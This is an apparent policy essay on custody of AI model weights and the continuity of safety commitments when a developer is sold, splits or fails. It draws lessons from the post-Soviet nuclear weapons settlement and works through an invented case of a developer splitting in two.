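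The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the government announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the FTC, the agency best placed to treat a broken public promise as deception.

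### Whether the accord binds xAI or SpaceX

The text commits "each of our companies", so whom it binds depends on which company Musk was signing for. Most reports at the time named xAI, including those by webindia123, Mascellino and Duball. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), also named xAI in its list of the six signatories. But TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) already called him "SpaceX's Elon Musk". By December, when the companies agreed deadlines with the government, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) named SpaceX as the signatory.

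Reporters may have been describing the same business in different ways, so this shift in naming is not evidence that xAI formally transferred its commitment to SpaceX. The accord's fourth layer is a stronger reason to look to SpaceX, because it requires a committee of the board of directors. SpaceX, as a corporation, has a board, but a limited liability company run by a managing member does not need one. If xAI LLC alone had made the promise, it might have had to create a board to keep it.

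Whether xAI or SpaceX is the party to the commitment matters little while Musk runs SpaceX and SpaceX owns xAI, but it would matter if SpaceX sold the AI business. If xAI is the party and SpaceX sells it as a company, the commitment goes with it. If SpaceX is the party, the buyer gets the models without the commitment, and SpaceX is left with promises about frontier models it no longer has.

### The deadlines

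The accord originally had no dates. The government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later agreed on some dates with the six companies, and the White House published them on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce when and how it will introduce technical controls |
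| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and aim to have independent directors meet as a committee to check compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The last deadline is also weaker than the others because the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. As FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now one of the task force's vice-chairs, wanted 23andMe's promises to bind its buyer, but the published deadlines don't apply that principle to AI developers.

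The companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to adopt minimum standards. If the old limit of 1 in 20 restricted answers were still in place, an auditor starting at SpaceX in December could test Grok against it. Under the June framework, the auditor can check whether xAI followed its procedure, but will have no published figure to test the result against unless SpaceX's January standards include one.

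## Which Soviet succession rules would work for model weights and commitments

When SpaceX bought xAI, nobody had to list xAI's older models or name a custodian for them, and a few months later xAI dropped its numeric limits. The Soviet settlement suggests six rules for gaps like these. Several of these rules worked because a warhead can only be in one place at a time, whereas weights can be copied.

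### How weights differ from warheads

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A ten-gigabit-per-second network connection can copy it in about thirteen minutes. Moving Ukraine's strategic warheads to Russia by train took more than two years, and both governments could count the warheads. A model's owner may never learn that a second copy exists if it does not monitor its network for large transfers.

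A developer can prove that it still has a file, but not that it has no other copy. *Proof of retention*, an online post about archived models, describes a way to do the first. The developer registers a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents, and then publishes a mathematical proof at regular intervals that the file it holds still matches it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the file.

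An expert can watch a plant take a warhead apart, but nothing similar works for deleting model weights. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a study of how to remove training data from models, warns that erasing records from one store does not establish that they are gone from backups, caches and other copies. The same applies to weights, because an auditor who watches a cloud company delete a file can't see whether there is a copy on another drive.

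Senior missile officers in Ukraine expected their warheads to last no more than 10 to 15 years. Stored weights, by contrast, do not decay if someone moves them to new drives before the old ones fail. Their commercial value falls quickly, but a model that is no longer worth selling can still do everything it could do before. jhallard's essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, which draws on several years' work at a frontier developer, predicts that a model the government had forced a developer to supply would no longer be among the best within three months.

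Anyone with an unencrypted copy and enough hardware can run the model. One server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a terabyte of weights. Encryption can separate custody from operational control, as the Soviet launch codes did for missiles in Ukraine. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format meant to make the weights useless to anyone without the key, which a separate system holds. The format doesn't protect that system, so a thief who gets both the file and the key can run the model. A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run them, so encryption protects frozen weights better than deployed ones.

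Safety training cannot replace a lock on a model, because further training can compromise it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards by training it on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Staff who have trained one model can often build another like it. According to jhallard, much of a developer's most valuable knowledge has never been written down, and Californian researchers can take it to a competitor at will. A buyer of Soviet weapons scientists' knowledge still needed uranium or plutonium, which governments could guard, whereas a buyer of AI expertise needs chips and data, which are much easier to obtain.

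The last difference makes the AI problem easier. No court or government could make Russia and Ukraine keep an agreement, but a judge can order a company to hand over a file and punish its directors if they refuse. The order will have little effect on a copy in another country, however.

### List everything first

The data the Soviet government supplied for START in 1990 gave the negotiators a common list of missiles and bombers. The list did not cover tactical weapons, which were harder to track, or the uranium at Ulba, which Kazakh officials found only after independence.

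A developer's inventory would have to include every model it has trained, released or not, and every modified version. It would record where each copy is, who has the keys, who has a licence and which promises apply. It should also include checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and the optimizer state (running figures that the training program keeps alongside the weights). *Unlearning at Scale* points out that identical weights with different optimizer states would diverge if training continued. An heir or a thief who wanted to continue training would therefore need both the weights and the optimizer state.

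Licences belong on the list because they can limit what an heir receives. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a law firm's briefing, explains that a company often can't transfer a non-exclusive licence without the licensor's consent. If a developer built its model on someone else's, the buyer of the weights might have no right to use them.

An inventory could most obviously fail by leaving out a copy that the developer has forgotten or prefers not to mention. Registered fingerprints would help an auditor confirm that the listed files exist, but *Proof of retention* concedes that a developer could register a file full of zeros and keep that. The auditor would therefore also have to check that each file is a real model. A complete inventory would also show a thief where to look, which is a good reason to give the locations only to the custodian and a regulator.

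### Name one custodian before the break-up

The four republics agreed at Alma-Ata on a single launch authority, days before the Soviet Union formally ended. Moving the weapons to Russia took until November 1996, and Ukraine used that time to bargain.

A developer would name its custodian while it was still solvent. The custodian could be one of the heirs, a nonprofit or a public body, but it would have to agree in advance and have secure storage ready. Waiting is risky because companies in financial trouble have often already cut their security staff and spending, as Baker Donelson notes. American bankruptcy law also generally overrides contract terms that take property from a company because it is insolvent. Giving the custodian a share of the encryption key from the start would be safer than transferring the weights only after a collapse.

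The custodian also needs money that creditors can't reach. *Proof of retention* estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model for thirty years, including spare copies, costs about $10,000, but guards, secure buildings and audits cost far more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would have bankrupted most frontier start-ups. The valuations behind that estimate are badly out of date, but an accident large enough to ruin a developer would still use up the money for guarding its models, unless the developer had put that money in a separate trust beforehand.

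A developer can also choose the wrong custodian. Russia was technically the best qualified of the four republics, and it was the one Ukraine most feared. A corporate custodian can change owners, as xAI did, so the developer should name a substitute and say who decides when the substitute takes over.

### Bind every heir to the old commitments

Under the Lisbon Protocol, all four successors took on the Soviet Union's START obligations and shared one ceiling. A shared ceiling works for warheads because a cut in one country makes up for an excess in another. But if several heirs promised to withhold a dangerous model, a release by any one of them would defeat the restraint of the others, so each would have to make the whole promise separately.

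The contract that divides the company would repeat each commitment for each heir. It would also require the heirs to impose the same terms on any later buyer, as the court-approved conditions did for 23andMe's genetic data. The heir that gets the weights may not get the people who tested them, so the other heir should have to help. Their contract could copy Article 25 of the EU AI Act, which requires the first provider of a high-risk system to help a new provider. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this help includes technical access as well as information.

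Old promises can also go out of date. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) find in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but quickly become outdated, while principles adapt better but are vaguer. xAI moved from rules towards principles when it replaced its numeric limits with an overall judgment. A reasonable compromise would let an heir replace an old test if an outside evaluator agreed that the new one was at least as strict.

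Binding every heir also takes time. START could not take effect until five states had ratified it, which took two and a half years, and no limits were in force in the meantime. A developer can avoid such a gap by requiring the old commitments to continue until every heir has signed the new ones.

### Make the other holders give up their copies by a date

Deadlines were met in some cases and missed in others in the 1990s. The last tactical weapons left Ukraine almost two months early, but Ukraine missed the Minsk deadline for its strategic ones. It met a later deadline with one day to spare, after two years of receiving fuel in exchange for its warheads.

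The other holders of a developer's weights would include cloud companies, contractors, licensees and any heir other than the custodian. Each would have to delete its copies by a fixed date, and a named officer would sign a statement that it had done so. A court could punish the officer for a false statement, though the statement would not prove deletion.

Encrypting the files before handing them out is a better safeguard. If a cloud company has only ever had an encrypted backup, the developer can make it and any forgotten encrypted copies unusable by destroying the key. Destroying the key does not help if someone has copied it or saved a decrypted file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights in very few places, such as the data centre where the developer trained the model and perhaps a few others. Each party to an agreement would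 then need to check the other's protection against insiders. The same study warns that security good enough to stop the most capable governments could take many years to build.

The rule can't work for published weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer that has released its weights, or let them leak, can't shut down the systems that other people build with them. For example, xAI couldn't recall Grok 1 by any deadline, because its weights are already public.

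### Pay the holders as they give up their copies

Ukraine gave Russia warheads in exchange for reactor fuel, month by month, so it kept the civilian value of its uranium without keeping the weapons. An heir that gives up its copy of a model could similarly receive cheap access to the model on the custodian's servers, which would let it keep serving customers without having the weights.

This kind of payment has an advantage over cash because the custodian can cut off access if it discovers a hidden copy. If a holder wants cash, the developer could pay in instalments for steps an auditor can observe, such as closing a service, handing over keys or admitting inspectors, and withhold the last instalment for a year or two.

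Even after paying a company to give up the weights, a custodian can't tell whether the company still has a copy. Russia, by contrast, knew whether a trainload of warheads had arrived. Paying can also reward delay. Ukraine held out the longest and received its fuel while Belarus and Kazakhstan were still asking for theirs. A developer can reduce what a cloud company gains by refusing to cooperate if it fixes the price in its original contracts, before anyone has a reason to hold out.

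### Give an outside party the right to enforce

START gave each side inspection rights and a commission to discuss complaints. The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine neither, so Ukraine had little recourse when Russia broke the agreement. This rule is therefore based partly on what the settlement lacked.

Outsiders are mostly in Ukraine's position, with no remedy against developers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that an outsider at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They propose that a laboratory first publish who has the power to stop its systems, which it can do alone. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop them, and a law would make the arrangement permanent. They also want to know whether anyone has ever used or tested that power, because otherwise there is only a claim that it works.

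When a developer ends, the enforcer of its commitments could be a state attorney general, as in OpenAI's memorandum with California, or an evaluator with a contractual right to sue. The enforcer would need notice before any transfer, because a court can take weeks to issue an order, and by then an heir could have copied the weights hundreds of times. An enforcer can also lack expertise or have its own interests. For example, a government that buys AI services from one of the heirs might not press that heir very hard, which is a reason to give more than one outsider the right to sue.

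### Proposals for escrow, wind-down plans and public custody

Several people have proposed parts of such a system, though mostly for other purposes. In an escrow, a neutral third party keeps something and releases it when a stated event occurs. Baker Donelson recommends that companies which depend on a supplier's model ask for an escrow that releases the weights to them if the supplier becomes insolvent, and reports that such terms are becoming more common. This protects customers from losing a service, but it gives the weights to more organizations just when the developer can no longer supervise their use. An escrow meant for safety would release the weights only to the chosen custodian.

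*Proof of retention* describes published proofs as strictly safer than escrow because they create no new copies. That is true while the developer is operating, but the proofs would stop when it shut down, and someone would still have to take the weights file.

A wind-down plan would set out how a developer could close without losing control of its models. The largest American banks must file such plans, often called living wills, to explain how regulators could wind them up in an orderly way. No frontier developer appears to have published one for its weights. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* proposes policies for a collapse of the AI boom, which it compares with the American housing bubble. If governments refuse to rescue failing developers, someone will need a plan for the weights.

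The plan could start with the inventory, the custodian and the trust fund. It should also specify who tells the cloud companies to stop running a model, and in what order. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* already suggests that developers set up a direct line to their cloud operators for emergency shutdowns.

Bankruptcy courts have so far given little guidance on how they will treat model weights. Builder.ai's parent company went into liquidation in Delaware in June 2025, in what Baker Donelson calls the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle, but the case mainly concerned allegations of fraud.

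Supporters of public custody make the most ambitious proposals. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and not leave it to the companies. Gomes wants an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

The most detailed design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note by the philosopher William MacAskill. Nine founding countries would jointly develop AGI. If technically feasible, they would encrypt the weights, give each founder a part, and decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founders agreed, so any four could block decryption. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's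 data centres. MacAskill's main aim is to stop the United States, which would have 52 per cent of the votes, from taking sole control. Each founder would have a share in the kind of technical veto that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan asked for and did not get.

In jhallard's view, government control of a developer would be self-defeating because researchers would leave, investors would withdraw, and officials would end up running a company that was no longer at the frontier. This is a strong argument against nationalising a working developer but a weak one against public custody of frozen weights. The custodian would not need the researchers or have to keep up with competitors, because its job would be to prevent anyone from using the weights.

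### An invented case: a developer that splits in two

Suppose a developer called Alder splits into two companies. Alder Research takes most of the scientists and the security team, and Alder Services takes the customers and most of the revenue. Alder has three models. It retired one of them two years ago, keeps another in service, and withheld the third after tests showed that it could carry out serious cyberattacks. Alder has promised to secure all its weights, to preserve retired models, and not to release the withheld model until an outside evaluator approves.

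| Model | Alder's own data centre | First cloud provider | Second cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | One copy | Encrypted backup | Unencrypted copy left over from when customers used the model |
| Deployed | One copy | Encrypted backup | Copies running on many servers |
| Withheld | One copy | Encrypted backup | None |

Without a special agreement, each heir might copy everything. The leftover file would stay at the second provider because neither heir would know about it. An inventory would find it. Alder could then have the provider delete the file, though it could not be sure that no other copy existed. Alder could also re-encrypt the frozen models with new keys. After that, it would have four main options.

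| Outcome | Who can run the withheld model | What happens to the promises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heir as custodian | Alder Research | Research keeps them, and Services promises not to rebuild the model without the same tests | Research could release the model or overcharge Services |
| Both heirs under the same duties | Either heir | Each heir owes all of them | Thieves have two targets, and either heir can release the model |
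| Independent custodian with split keys | Nobody alone | The keyholders can prevent a breach as well as complain about one | Unsuitable for a busy service, and lost keys could lock the model for good |
| Deletion | Nobody, unless someone rebuilds it | Alder breaks its promise to preserve retired models | Nobody can fully prove it or reverse it |

**One heir as custodian** is closest to the Soviet outcome. Alder Research is the natural choice because, like Russia, it has the specialists. But it would have little revenue, so Alder Services would have to help pay for guarding the weights. Services would use the deployed model through servers that Research controls. The arrangement is simple and leaves few copies, but it depends on how Research behaves.

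**Putting both heirs under the same duties** would be the easiest option to negotiate, because neither would have to give anything up, but it would also be the least secure. If each heir had a 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 3.96 per cent, even if both had made identical commitments.

**Split keys** would require more engineering. Alder could divide the key to the withheld model into five shares, one each for the two heirs, an independent custodian, a state regulator and an outside evaluator. If any three shares could unlock the model, the heirs would need at least one outsider's agreement, but the three outsiders could unlock it without either heir. Requiring four shares would prevent this and let any two parties block a request, but losing two shares would lock the model permanently.

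The keyholders would then need a way to test the model without giving anyone the decrypted file. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares two methods. With multi-party computation, several computers run a model jointly while none of them sees all the weights, but a model with seven billion parameters takes about five minutes to produce each token, or piece of a word. A 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours, and Alder's model is more than a hundred times larger. A secure enclave, a protected area of hardware that shields data from the machine's operator, adds less than 7 per cent to the running cost, but its users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

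A small trial supports the enclave approach. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute put a model and a set of biology questions into one enclave. Both sides had to approve each computation, and the enclave issued certificates that it had run only approved code. The evaluation took under two hours, but the model was GPT-2, which was already public and is tiny by current standards. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to need significant engineering work.

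**Deletion** would suit the withheld model if Alder saw no future use for it. Destroying the key would make the first provider's backup unusable, and Alder would wipe its own copy. But Alder Research's scientists could probably train a similar model within months, so both heirs would still have to promise to apply the same tests to whatever they built next. Deletion would also prevent anyone from studying how the model planned its attacks, and it could destroy evidence if someone were suing Alder.

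A mixture of rules looks best for Alder. Alder Research would keep the deployed model and sell Alder Services access to it on fixed terms, since split keys would be too slow for a service that changes every day. The withheld model would go under split keys, and so would the retired one, because Alder has promised to preserve it and nobody needs to run it often.

### Objections and replies

A sole custodian may abuse its position. Russia later attacked Ukraine, which had sent it nuclear weapons. An AI custodian could overcharge the other heir for access or secretly use a withheld model. The most important safeguard is that companies, unlike Russia, are subject to a court. A contract can fix the price of access in advance, and a judge can replace a custodian that breaks the terms. Split keys also prevent secret use, at least while the model is in storage.

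Strict rules may also deter buyers. A buyer that has to guard every old model and keep every old promise will offer less, and if no buyer comes forward, the weights may end up in an office with no security staff. That could be worse than a sale with weak conditions. The winning bidder for 23andMe accepted strict terms and still paid the most, but it was a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, and a failing AI developer may not have such a bidder.

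Separating the frozen models from the sale would help. A rescuer could buy the deployed model and the business, while the custodian took the withheld and retired models along with the money to guard them. Creditors also have some reason to pay for security during a sale, because a bankrupt developer that stops guarding its weights could lose its legal rights in them as well as the files. Baker Donelson explains that the law protects weights mainly as trade secrets, and only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret.

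Contracts would help but would not be enough. A developer could adopt most of the six rules by contract now, and Baker Donelson regards careful contracts and early planning as the most reliable protection available. Rosenbacke and colleagues add some historical support, having examined fifty older safeguards from other fields and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a bankrupt company can often abandon its obligations. Developers also have little commercial reason to pay for protections that mostly benefit strangers, and the careless ones, whose weights most need a custodian, are the least likely to appoint one voluntarily.

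The hardest objection to answer concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. By late 2026 the best of them were only a few months behind the best closed models. Even if Alder locks away its withheld model, the public may soon have one just as capable. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, similarly argued in a commentary on Anthropic's Mythos model that the next developer to reach the same abilities might deploy them widely or publish the weights. Gomes adds that restricting access can push users towards unsupervised providers.

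This limits how long custody is worth paying for, but even a few months may give software companies enough time to fix the flaws that a withheld model could exploit. The keyholders should therefore review custody periodically. Once a year, they could test each frozen model in an enclave against the best public one and stop paying for heavy security when the public model is clearly more capable. They would have to compare specific dangerous abilities as well as overall scores, because a model that is mediocre at most things may still be unusually good at something dangerous.
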